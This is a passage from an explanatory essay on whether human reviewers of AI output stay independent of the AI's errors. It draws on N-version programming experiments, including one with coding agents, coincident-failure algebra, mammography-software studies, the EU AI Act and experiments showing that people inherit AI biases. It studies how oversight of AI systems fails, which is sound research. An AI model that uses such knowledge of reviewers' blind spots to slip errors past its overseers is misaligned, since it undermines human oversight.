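Suppose two of three radar points are in the same place. A program that measures the angle between two directions then has only one direction to work with, and a program that draws a circle through three points has only two. Both programmers could forget to allow for this, even though they chose different algorithms and made different mistakes.

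The same could happen in code review, where the line that restores the dangerous characters may be easy to miss however one reads the code. So an overlap between the AI's errors and a trained reviewer's misses doesn't prove that the training caused it. Small changes in working conditions probably wouldn't remove the overlap either, since Brilliant and colleagues thought that minor differences in the programmers' environment would have done little to prevent faults of this kind.

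### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to 23 AI models running in five agent systems, the software that lets a model edit files and run programs. They asked for versions in three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. The 48 versions that passed all 200 acceptance tests were then run on a million random inputs.

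Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if they failed independently. This is 3.7 times as many, a smaller excess than among the students. The two excesses aren't a fair comparison of people and AI, because they depend on how many programs there were and how often each one failed.

Much of the overlap came from one misunderstanding. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle can be far larger than necessary, because a circle with the triangle's longest side as its diameter also contains all three.

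Changing the programming language or the agent system didn't prevent this. Within each language, there were 419 joint failures, although independence predicted about 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The models may have been trained on much of the same data.

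Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted the inputs on which at least two members failed. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 11,844 of the groups never failed.

One very bad program accounts for a lot of that improvement. It failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 combined, but two sound programs could always outvote it. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, and the worst failed 419 times. Voting removed most of the failures peculiar to one program, but it couldn't correct a misunderstanding that two members of a group shared.

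Ron and colleagues used a single task and ran each combination of model, agent system and language once. Another run would probably give different counts.

### From programmers to reviewers

These experiments show that working separately isn't enough to make people's errors independent. The 27 students had only a specification, similar courses in mathematics and programming, and perhaps some textbooks in common, yet they often failed together. A reviewer who has also learned the AI's way of judging may well do worse, but the experiments didn't test this. Nobody taught the students a procedure for the launch problem, so there was no comparison that could show how much learning one would add to shared errors.

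Someone who favours teaching could also cite this result. If people's errors overlap this much without training, untaught reviewers were never fully independent, so a course has less independence to destroy.

Reviewing also differs from writing a program. The students started with a blank page, whereas a reviewer sees the AI's answer and perhaps its reasons, which could draw the reviewer towards the same mistake. But the reviewer only has to notice that something is wrong and stop the work, without producing the right answer or winning a majority vote. Bishop similarly compares a vote of three programs with a pair that shuts a system down whenever the two disagree. The pair is unsafe only if both programs are faulty, and its risk can be as low as a third of the vote's.

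Learning the AI's procedure should make a reviewer better at catching the AI's slips in following it, but worse at catching errors that the procedure itself produces. In the code-review example, the AI made a slip when it cleaned the wrong text, but it was following a flawed procedure when it trusted a cleaning function that a later line undid. A trial would therefore make the course look helpful if it contained only slips and harmful if it contained only errors produced by the procedure.

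*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. A course could likewise make each reviewer more reliable and the reviewers more alike, but their individual scores would show only the first effect.

An organisation also can't assume that its reviewers are independent just because it has never seen a joint failure. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, give the example of a system with three programs. Each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures. Engineers who took this as evidence of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at three in 100 million hours,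 which is more than 300 times too low.

Reviewers of AI work could mislead an organisation even more easily. In Butler and Finelli's example, a tester can compare the programs' outputs with the right answers. But when a reviewer accepts an AI's wrong answer in everyday review, there is no disagreement to prompt anyone to look again.

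## The case for understanding the AI's method while judging by another

A reviewer can know exactly how an AI decides that a piece of code is safe and still decide in some other way. A reviewer who knows that the AI trusts cleaning functions might ignore the function and judge the code by typing hostile text into the page, as the untrained colleague did. Knowing the AI's procedure still helps, because it gives the reviewer a reason to start with text that becomes dangerous only if a later line decodes it. The colleague could run the same test but would have no particular reason to start with it.

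People who take this third view accept that overseers who share the AI's method will share its failures. They would teach overseers where the AI fails and how to trace its steps, but have them reach their verdicts by a different method. On this view, overseers can learn how the AI judges without losing their independence, as long as they don't judge the same way themselves.

### Two methods instead of one

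In their formula for joint failure, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both people came from one pool, with one difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller gave each method its own difficulty function. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain the result for programs in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), but the algebra applies equally well to an AI and its reviewer.

Let a(x) be the probability that someone using method A fails on case x, and b(x) the probability for someone using method B. If the two work separately, they both fail on case x with probability a(x) × b(x). To average this over all cases, write each probability as its mean plus a deviation for the particular case:

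**a(x) = mean of a + α(x)  and  b(x) = mean of b + β(x)**

Multiplying the two gives four terms. Two of them consist of a mean times a deviation, and these disappear in the average, because deviations from a mean always average to zero. That leaves:

**P(both fail) = (mean of a × mean of b) + mean of (α × β)**

The last term is the covariance. With a single method, α and β are equal on every case, so their product is a square and can't be negative. With two methods, the covariance is negative if A tends to do worse than usual where B does better than usual. The pair then fails together less often than two independent checkers would, which *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* calls "better than independent failure behavior". Littlewood later showed in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that this is also possible in theory for redundant systems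 in general, including hardware.

The made-up AI that errs on 2% of easy cases and 18% of hard ones can serve as an example. Suppose its reviewer uses a method with the opposite pattern:

| Cases | AI errs | Reviewer would miss the error | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Hard half | 18% | 10% | 1.8% |
| All cases | 10% | 30% | 1.4% |

"Easy" and "hard" here mean easy and hard for the AI. If the AI and the reviewer failed independently, both would fail in 3.0% of cases, but the covariance lowers this by 1.6 points, to 1.4%. In a thousand cases, the AI makes 100 errors and this reviewer misses 14 of them. A reviewer with the same average miss rate who found the same cases hard as the AI does would miss 46. If planted errors fall evenly on easy and hard cases, the coincident-failure ratio is 14% / 30%, or about 0.47.

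Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming such a favourable pattern, a negative covariance, in a real project. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in the other set, which came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call that second case rather contrived. Results were also mixed for the students who looked for faults in railway-signalling programs.

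A second method can still help when the covariance is positive. If one person uses method A and another uses B, their joint failure rate is never higher than the average of the rates for two users of A and two users of B. That average exceeds the mixed pair's rate by half the mean of (a − b)², which can't be negative. But the mixed pair can fail together more often than two users of the better method.

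A negative covariance also does not make up for poor work. Suppose a reviewer misses 95% of errors on the cases that are easy for the AI and 45% on the hard ones. The covariance is −2.0 points, which is better than in the table, but joint failure is 5.0%, the same as for the reviewer who tossed a coin.

### Choosing the second method

Littlewood and colleagues advise managers that if method A works best on one class of cases, the second team should use a method that is equally good overall but works best on the rest. They add that managers seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of their methods well enough to follow this advice.

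The third view's best argument for teaching is that reviewers who know the AI's method can choose a different way to check its work. A reviewer who knows nothing about the AI would cover its weak points only by chance, but one who knows that it trusts cleaning functions can pick a check that doesn't depend on them. According to Littlewood and Miller, a method amounts to a series of decisions, and people who make those decisions differently are likely to fail differently. Learning to follow the AI's method shows reviewers which decisions it makes and where they could usefully make different ones.

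The algebra still works if someone other than the reviewer understands the AI's method, though. A manager could study the AI's errors, work out that someone should type encoded text into every page, and give that instruction to reviewers who have never seen the AI's reasoning. Those reviewers couldn't improvise when a case didn't fit the instruction, but they would have less opportunity to pick up the AI's habits.

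Engineers often force diversity in the evidence a system uses. An aircraft may carry instruments that estimate its speed or altitude from different physical principles, so a disturbance to one is less likely to affect the others. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this reduces shared failures in the sensors but doesn't guarantee independence in the software that processes their readings. Two reviewers could likewise look at different evidence and draw the same mistaken conclusion.

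How an organisation combines the verdicts also matters. Suppose that out of ten cases, reviewer A always fails on cases 1 and 2, B on cases 2 and 3, and C on cases 1 and 3. A majority vote gets all three of those cases wrong, one more than any reviewer would alone. But if any one reviewer can stop the work, no error gets through, because all three never fail on the same case. Littlewood and Miller proved that when a single objection is enough, spreading people as evenly as possible over the available methods is best, other things being equal. With five reviewers and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. They found no such simple rule for majority votes.

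### A reader with a machine's advice

So far, we have assumed that the AI and the reviewer work separately. In practice, a reviewer usually sees what the AI has produced, so whether the AI gets a case right can change the reviewer's chances of getting it right. Strigini and colleagues modelled this effect in breast screening with software that marks suspicious features on X-rays.

The software's designers tried to separate detection from diagnosis, much as the third view recommends. They meant the marks to show readers where to look, and left readers to decide whether a feature was likely to be cancer. They emphatically told readers not to use the software for diagnosis, and put the marks on low-resolution copies of the X-rays to reinforce the message.

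The model covers only patients who have cancer. For each kind of case x, it takes the reader's miss rate when the machine has failed to mark the cancer and subtracts the miss rate when the machine has marked it. The difference is t(x). The reader's overall miss rate on that kind of case is then:

**miss rate = miss rate when the machine succeeds + (machine's failure rate × t)**

If t is 1, the reader is right exactly when the machine is right, and so adds nothing. If t is 0, the reader is right equally often whether the machine is right or wrong. The reader may still do worse than they would without the machine, because the marks can distract even a reader who ignores them.

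Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with figures that are realistic in size but don't describe any actual product:

| Cancers | Share of cancers | Machine fails | Reader misses when machine fails | Reader misses when machine succeeds | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% | 0.04 |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% | 0.50 |

With these figures, readers in ordinary screening miss 0.189 of all cancers. Suppose engineers can cut the machine's failure rate by 90%, but only for one kind of cancer. Doing this for the easy cancers, which are nine-tenths of the total, lowers the overall miss rate only to 0.187, while doing it for the difficult ones lowers it to 0.171. Improving the machine on easy cancers hardly helps because readers do almost as well on them when the machine fails as when it works. Even a perfect machine would leave the miss rate at 0.166 unless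 the readers changed.

The machine's failures add 0.023 to the miss rate. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average t gives only 0.009. The other 0.014 is again a covariance, this time between the machine's failure rate and t, because the machine fails most often on the cancers where its failures affect the reader most.

The same formula can show how teaching might change the overall miss rate. Suppose readers learned which difficult cancers the machine tends to leave unmarked, and their miss rate on those fell from 90% to 65%. The overall rate would fall from 0.189 to 0.179. If they did as well on unmarked difficult cancers as on marked ones, it would fall to 0.169, slightly lower than with the tenfold improvement to the machine. But suppose the course didn't help with difficult cancers and made readers trust the software too much on easy ones, so that they missed 60% of the unmarked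 easy cancers instead of 18%. The overall rate would then rise to 0.215.

### Learning where the machine fails

Strigini and colleagues had no data on whether experience with the software does more to make readers complacent or to help them spot its failures. But they gave a reason to doubt that readers would learn much from experience alone. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened have cancer, and the machine marks most of those cancers. If exactly one in a hundred had cancer, the illustrative figures would mean about one unmarked cancer per thousand patients, and readers wouldn't immediately hear about the ones they also missed. By studying a collection of known failures, a reader could learn in an afternoon what might otherwise take years to notice. This is a good argument for learning about an AI, even for someone who opposes teaching its procedure.

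Data from one trial suggest how much readers have to gain. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the trial, in which 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with the software's marks and once without. The original researchers had found no significant difference, on average, between the two conditions.

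Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that the average masked opposite effects. They measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it unaided, and each reader's ability by the share of patients with cancer they recalled for more tests minus the share of healthy patients they recalled. Then they estimated how the software changed the chance of catching a cancer for each combination of difficulty and ability.

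The software's marks raised the detection rate of the 44 less able readers on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). They lowered the detection rate of the six ablest readers on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The software had failed to mark most of the harder cancers correctly. In earlier work on the same trial, the researchers had also found that the software tended to make errors on the cases that readers got wrong.

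So the readers with the best methods of their own, who should have needed the software least, lost the most when it failed. The finding rests on six readers, and the researchers chose how to divide the groups after seeing the data, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. But Povyakalo and colleagues also cite two studies that used cases chosen because the software often marked them wrongly. Radiologists in those studies caught significantly fewer cancers with the software than without it.

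None of this work compared readers who knew the software's weak points with readers who didn't. It shows that the software's failure to mark a cancer can mislead a skilled reader, but not whether a list of the software's typical failures would prevent this. A reader who has the list must still remember it while looking at an X-ray with no marks on it.

### What European law asks overseers to understand

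Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes close to the third view, though it doesn't mention independence of method. It calls for overseers to understand a high-risk system's capacities and limitations and to interpret its output correctly. In the European Commission's current text, overseers must also be able to monitor the system for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance, to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. The provider has to make all this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate".

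The article doesn't tell overseers how to reach their own verdicts. Its drafters saw the danger of over-reliance, since they included a duty to stay aware of automation bias, but an overseer can be well aware of that danger and still have no other method of judging.

The rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, goes further by requiring at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule doesn't require the two people to use different methods, so two graduates of the same course could satisfy it and still make the same mistakes, as Eckhardt and Lee's pool of programmers would.

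Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Article 113*, which the EU amended in 2026, sets later starting dates for the part of the Act that includes it. According to European Parliament Research, these are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU delayed the rules partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards on high-risk systems. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

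### Keeping two methods apart

This argument assumes that a person can understand two methods and use only one. Teachers do so whenever they work out how a pupil reached a wrong answer. But a teacher usually knows the right answer and is more skilled than the pupil. An overseer may have neither advantage, and may also see the AI get hundreds of cases right for every one it gets wrong.

Ghanem thinks that people and AI models start out usefully independent of each other, because they learn in different ways, from different material and for different purposes. For example, small changes to an image that reliably fool AI classifiers affect people much less, and only when people have very little time to look. But Ghanem argues that exposure to the AI reduces this independence. Independence is a relation between the reviewer and the AI, so a reviewer can lose it without becoming less competent.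 Someone who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view is already a less independent check on that case.

Ghanem's evidence includes an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. Ghanem thinks they had adopted the assistant's assumptions. But the participants were writing code, and the experiment didn't compare how often they missed the AI's errors with how often they missed comparable errors from elsewhere. Ghanem lists the erosion of independence as a hypothesis still to be tested. It predicts that reviewers will have a higher coincident-failure ratio if they see the AI's verdict before recording their own, and Ghanem would abandon it if the order made no difference. That test would detect a verdict's influence on a single case, but not a habit that forms over months.

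Supporters of the third view can reply that some methods are harder to abandon than others. A reviewer who has typed hostile text into a page and seen the database run it doesn't need to weigh the AI's reasoning. Ghanem similarly treats mathematical proofs and analysis tools that follow fixed rules as independent of the AI for the kinds of error they cover. But a tool that checks for unsafe memory handling can't check whether the right people have access to a page. Somebody also still has to choose which tests to run, and a reviewer who has absorbed the AI's idea of what might go wrong may choose tests that the AI's code will pass.

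Where the verdict depends on judgment, a reviewer may switch methods without noticing. Strigini and colleagues doubted that X-ray readers treat finding a feature and judging it as separate steps, whatever their instructions. They thought readers might unknowingly let the software's marks affect their judgment. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which over-reliance on automation affected experts as well as novices and persisted despite training and instruction. Just telling overseers to understand the AI's method but not use it may therefore achieve little.

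Such a change would also be hard for anyone else to see. Suppose the reviewer who misses 50% of errors on easy cases and 10% on hard ones begins to judge some cases as the AI does, missing 10% of errors on the easy ones and 50% on the hard ones. Once the reviewer does this on half of all cases, joint failure has risen from 1.4% to 3.0%, the same rate as if the reviewer and the AI erred independently. If the reviewer switches completely, it reaches 4.6%. The average miss rate stays at 30% throughout, so a manager who tested the reviewer with planted errors, spread evenly over easy and hard cases, would get the same score every time.

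## Do people who learn from an AI keep its errors?

Experimenters can test whether reviewers drift towards an AI's way of judging. They let people work with an AI, switch it off, and look at the mistakes those people make alone. While the AI's answer is on the screen, people may only be deferring to it. If they keep making the same errors without it, they have learned something from it.

### Repeating an AI's errors without it

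Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this directly with a medical task that almost anyone could do. Each picture showed a "tissue sample" of 2,500 dark and light cells. A sample with more dark cells than light was positive for a made-up disease, though half the participants learned the opposite rule. Some people classified the samples without help, while others saw a label above each picture, supposedly from an AI. The labels were correct except on samples with 40% dark cells, which the AI always called positive. In the first two experiments, these samples made up ten of the 60, so the AI was right five times out of six.

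In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, people who saw the labels misclassified 2.2 of those ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for people working alone. The next two experiments had 199 and 197 participants from an online panel, and some of them lost or gained the AI's help partway through. The table shows how often they misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
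|---|---|---|---|
| Second | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, people improved after losing the AI but still made more than three times as many of these errors as people who had never had it. In the third, they didn't improve significantly. People who worked alone first weren't protected either, since their error rate jumped as soon as the labels appeared.

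The bias also spread to samples that the AI had never labelled. Both experiments included five samples that were half dark and half light, so they had no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified an average of 3.7 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for people who hadn't used it yet.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may have needed time to start paying attention again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The spread of errors to ambiguous samples favours the second explanation, and so does people's accuracy on samples that the AI got right. A sample with 60% dark cells is as close to the boundary as one with 40%, so inattentive people should have made mistakes on both. But in the third experiment, people who had used the AI later misclassified 33% of the samples with 40% dark cells and only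 1% of those with 60%.

A person could have produced the AI's labels by calling a sample positive whenever at least 40% of its cells were dark. Anyone who learned that threshold, knowingly or not, would produce this pattern of errors.

If these people had then reviewed the same AI and accepted its verdict whenever it matched their own, they would have missed about 33% of its errors, compared with 7% for people who hadn't used it. The planted errors could come from a second AI with the opposite fault, which calls samples with 60% dark cells negative. People who had used the first AI would miss about 1% of those errors, compared with 4% for the others. The coincident-failure ratio would rise from about 2 to more than 20. The miss rates on the planted errors are too low to give precise ratios, but the increase is very large.

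In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected mistakes in the AI's recommendations. Participants' error rates varied widely, so the average of 33% doesn't describe a typical participant.

### What people learn from an accurate algorithm

People in those experiments had almost nothing to gain from the AI, because they could do the task nearly perfectly without it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used harder tasks and also tested an accurate algorithm.

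In one experiment, 120 people watched moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They gave their estimate before they saw an algorithm's, so they couldn't copy its answer to that case. Each person worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always right, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made errors as large as the biased algorithm's but in random directions.

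| | Before using an algorithm | With the biased algorithm | With the accurate algorithm | With the random-error algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias to the right, in points | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Average size of error, in points | 15.0 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 14.4 |

The biased algorithm made people more biased, and the accurate one made them more accurate. The random-error algorithm changed neither measure significantly. In follow-ups where people used a single algorithm for longer, both effects grew with practice. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two effects were equally strong.

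In another experiment, people glanced at twelve faces and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. The right answer was "more sad" half the time, but an initial group answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on those answers amplified the bias, classifying 65% of cases as "more sad". Fifty new participants then worked with the network. Their own first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they used it and 56.3% while they used it, reaching 61.4% in the last of six blocks.

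People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's did not become significantly more biased. This was partly because the network's answers were more biased to begin with, but participants also picked up less of the network's bias if they thought its answers came from a person.

These two experiments are weaker evidence of lasting change than Vicente and Matute's, because participants answered each case moments after seeing the algorithm's answer to the previous one. Glickman and Sharot did run a before-and-after test, using Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When they asked it for financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of the pictures, and then chose again. They picked the white man 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after.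 In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Glickman and Sharot say it is not yet known how long such effects last.

An AI that people would use for real work is mostly right and sometimes wrong in a consistent way, so a reviewer could learn both its skill and its errors. None of these experiments could show both effects at once. Vicente and Matute's participants made hardly any errors on their own, which left little room for improvement, and the accurate algorithm made no errors for people to learn.

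### When the AI gives reasons

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) separated the effect of seeing an AI's reasons from the effect of seeing its answers. Of these studies, it is the closest to teaching a reasoning procedure, because an overseer who learns to follow an AI also sees more than its answers.

In the first study, 607 laypeople decided whether to lend money to strangers. Lenders doubled their money if the borrower repaid and lost it all otherwise. They saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and agreeableness. They made ten decisions alone, then twenty with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then judged the first ten borrowers again without the AI. One group also saw coloured bars showing how much each trait had raised or lowered the prediction. Lenders didn't learn the outcome of any loan until the end.

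Bauer and colleagues inferred from the decisions how much weight people gave each trait. People who had seen only predictions went back to roughly their old weights once the AI was gone. Those who had also seen the bars kept some of what they had learned. Like the AI, they had already treated competitiveness as a bad sign and patience as a good one. Their weight on competitiveness rose by about 150%, and their weight on patience by about 60%. The AI gave almost no weight to agreeableness, the trait people had relied on most. They relied on it less while the bars were visible, but afterwards returned to their original view.

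The group that saw explanations ended up making worse decisions. Working alone at the end, they made the more profitable choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for people who had seen only predictions. The two groups had started almost level, at 60.7% and 60.3%.

Much of the damage came from decisions about borrowers with the highest competitiveness scores. The AI counted this trait against them, but it also used the other nine traits and often still predicted that they would repay. When it did, people who saw the bars refused the loan 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who didn't see them. The people who had seen the bars remained too suspicious of such borrowers when they worked alone. Their errors came from taking one part of the AI's reasoning without the rest, not from copying an error the AI had made.

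The second study involved 153 people who worked in the German property industry. They estimated asking prices per square metre for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne that differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Some saw an AI's price estimate, some also saw how many euros each feature had added or taken away, and others had no help. Bauer and colleagues asked directly what each feature was worth, before and after, and modelled the change as a weighted average:

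**belief afterwards = a × belief before + (1 − a) × the AI's explanation**

The value of a would be 1 for an expert who learned nothing and 0 for one who adopted the AI's view completely. Explanations moved beliefs about a quarter of the way towards the AI's figures, while price estimates alone had no significant effect. Experts who had been confident of a belief moved much further if the AI's figure matched their view of whether the feature raised or lowered the price.

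The experts then priced a flat in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany with a very different property market, without any help. For a district with few Green voters, the average price was €3,140 among those who had seen explanations and €4,752 among those who had never had help. For a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €5,231. The AI had never priced a flat in Chemnitz. In its explanations for the two western cities, the difference between the two kinds of district was about €1,265, but for Chemnitz the averages from experts who had seen explanations were €2,952 apart. Each average comes from only a few people, and the three groups didn't differ significantly in how close they came to actual prices.

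This evidence bears on whether overseers can follow one method and judge by another. Seeing the AI's reasons shifted these participants' own weights, even though nobody asked them to adopt the AI's. They also changed most where they already leaned the AI's way. A reviewer who responded like this would probably keep the beliefs that conflicted with the AI's and become surer of the ones they shared with it, including any that were wrong.

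Answers alone had a lasting effect in Vicente and Matute's experiments but not in these, likely because their task depended on a single cue, the share of dark cells, so people could infer the AI's rule from its answers. In these experiments, people would have had to work out the weights of ten traits from twenty predictions, which nobody could easily do.

### The nurse practitioner who learned to anticipate a model

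One hospital report describes someone who was actually overseeing an AI. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, runs a clinic for children whose kidneys are swollen because urine doesn't drain properly. She reads their ultrasounds and decides which children need an invasive scan. She also oversaw a model that predicts how severe a case is. The model was in a silent trial, so it ran on new patients' data but its predictions weren't supposed to affect care.

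Rickard found she could predict how the model would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children she sent for a further, invasive scan fell from 80% to 58%, according to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*. Kwong and colleagues, who described the case in a medical journal in 2024, call the effect "induced belief revision". They judged the change beneficial because it spared children the invasive scan.

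This is a single case with no comparison group. SickKids attributes the change to Rickard's repeated exposure to the model, but she also gained three years of experience. The team acknowledges that collecting and labelling data can change a clinician's intuition even without a model's predictions. A lower scan rate is an improvement only if the children who went without a scan didn't need one.

The case still shows how an AI could influence care it wasn't meant to affect. This influence could also spoil a trial, because a clinician's agreement with the model is weaker evidence that the model is right if the clinician has learned its way of reasoning. Rickard's team suggests limiting clinicians' exposure to a model under test, especially where one person provides most of the care.

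### Whether a warning helps

If people pick up an AI's errors because they trust it too much, a warning might protect them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this using the same tissue samples, with 175, 198 and 243 participants in three experiments. In the first, they told some people that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. In the other two, some people read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows error rates on the samples that the AI always got wrong:

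| Experiment | What people learned about the AI | AI phase | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning, but no AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

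Warned people made fewer of the AI's errors in every experiment, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In the first experiment, warned and unwarned people didn't differ significantly once they were working alone. The second experiment gives the best evidence for warnings, because warned people made significantly fewer of the AI's errors over the whole task.

In the third, the warning hardly helped while people had the AI's help, and warned people made eight times as many of these errors as people without it. Afterwards, the rates were 24% for unwarned people, 15% for warned people and 6% for those who had never had help. The unwarned group still differed significantly from the group that never had help, but the warned group no longer did. Vicente and Matute conclude from this that the warning reduced the lasting bias. However, the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly,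 and the warned group's rate was still more than twice that of people who had never had help. Vicente and Matute also found no evidence that warnings stopped the bias from spreading to ambiguous samples.

People learned from these warnings that the AI made mistakes, and from one of them how many, but not where it made them. In the first experiment, people given no accuracy figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, yet they still made the most errors. Training on where the AI fails would have taught them to count carefully whenever a sample was nearly balanced. Such training might work much better, but these experiments didn't test it.

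### From these experiments to trained reviewers

Most of the people in these experiments learned through exposure to the AI, without anyone teaching them its procedure and discussing its weak points. Open teaching could make the problem worse, because it gives people more to adopt, and the property experts shifted only when they saw reasons. It could also help by letting people examine a rule before they follow it. A participant told that the AI's rule was "positive from 40% dark cells upwards" would have seen at once that it contradicted the instructions.

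Vicente and Matute's AI also failed in one fixed way, which is easier to learn than the scattered mistakes of a real system. Glickman and Sharot's results with a random-error algorithm suggest that people don't pick up a bias from random errors. If so, reviewers would tend to keep the errors that an AI's procedure produces on a whole class of cases, but not its occasional errors.

The sessions were also short. Vicente and Matute's later experiments took about 15 minutes, and participants were tested without the AI immediately after working with it. A reviewer may work with an AI for years, which allows more time to pick up the AI's habits but also more chances to discover that an approved case was wrong. Participants in these tasks seldom or never had such chances.

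Experts may respond differently from the students and online volunteers who made up most of the samples. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology trainees worked with a language model's estimates in view. Misleading estimates nearly halved the less experienced trainees' accuracy on cancers but left advanced trainees' accuracy intact. Some experts may also trust an AI too little. *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) found that Danish family doctors changed their minds 41% less in response to an AI's prediction than to an equally accurate urine test. However, the property professionals took on the AI's weights despite their expertise.

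Months of routine work with an AI may also weaken experts' skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study that measured this directly. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced specialists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the specialists found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

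That study measured loss of skill, not whether people copied an AI's mistakes. If a reviewer's skills have declined evenly, they miss more mistakes no matter who made them, so their coincident-failure ratio could stay at 1 even as they missed more of the AI's errors.

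## How far human and AI errors overlap, with and without the AI's reasoning in view

Teaching reviewers an AI's reasoning procedure can only destroy independence they already have. Researchers measure that independence by giving people and AI models the same questions separately and counting how often both answer incorrectly.

### People and models working separately

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, did this with 3,957 questions from eight collections. Some were factual, while others resembled oversight work, such as deciding whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. The study involved 416 people recruited online. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The table compares these committees with Claude Sonnet 4.6,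 an Anthropic model:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The committees were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13.0% (37.5% × 34.7%), but both were wrong on 22.0%. So even without any teaching, the committees' errors were far from independent of Sonnet's. The committees still correctly answered more than a third of the questions Sonnet got wrong.

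This overlap is often measured by the correlation between two parties' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both parties fail on exactly the same questions. On the questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, the correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. People were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did in seven of the eight collections.

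We can learn little about everyday review from the 12.7%, because the researchers deliberately chose collections on which a test model scored below 70%. An AI that was right 99% of the time would leave people at most 1% of cases to correct. The correlation also doesn't show that people and models think alike. Some questions are harder than others, and that alone makes errors coincide, as it did for Eckhardt and Lee's programmers. When a question has many possible answers, a person and an AI can both be wrong but give different answers, which might prompt somebody to look again.

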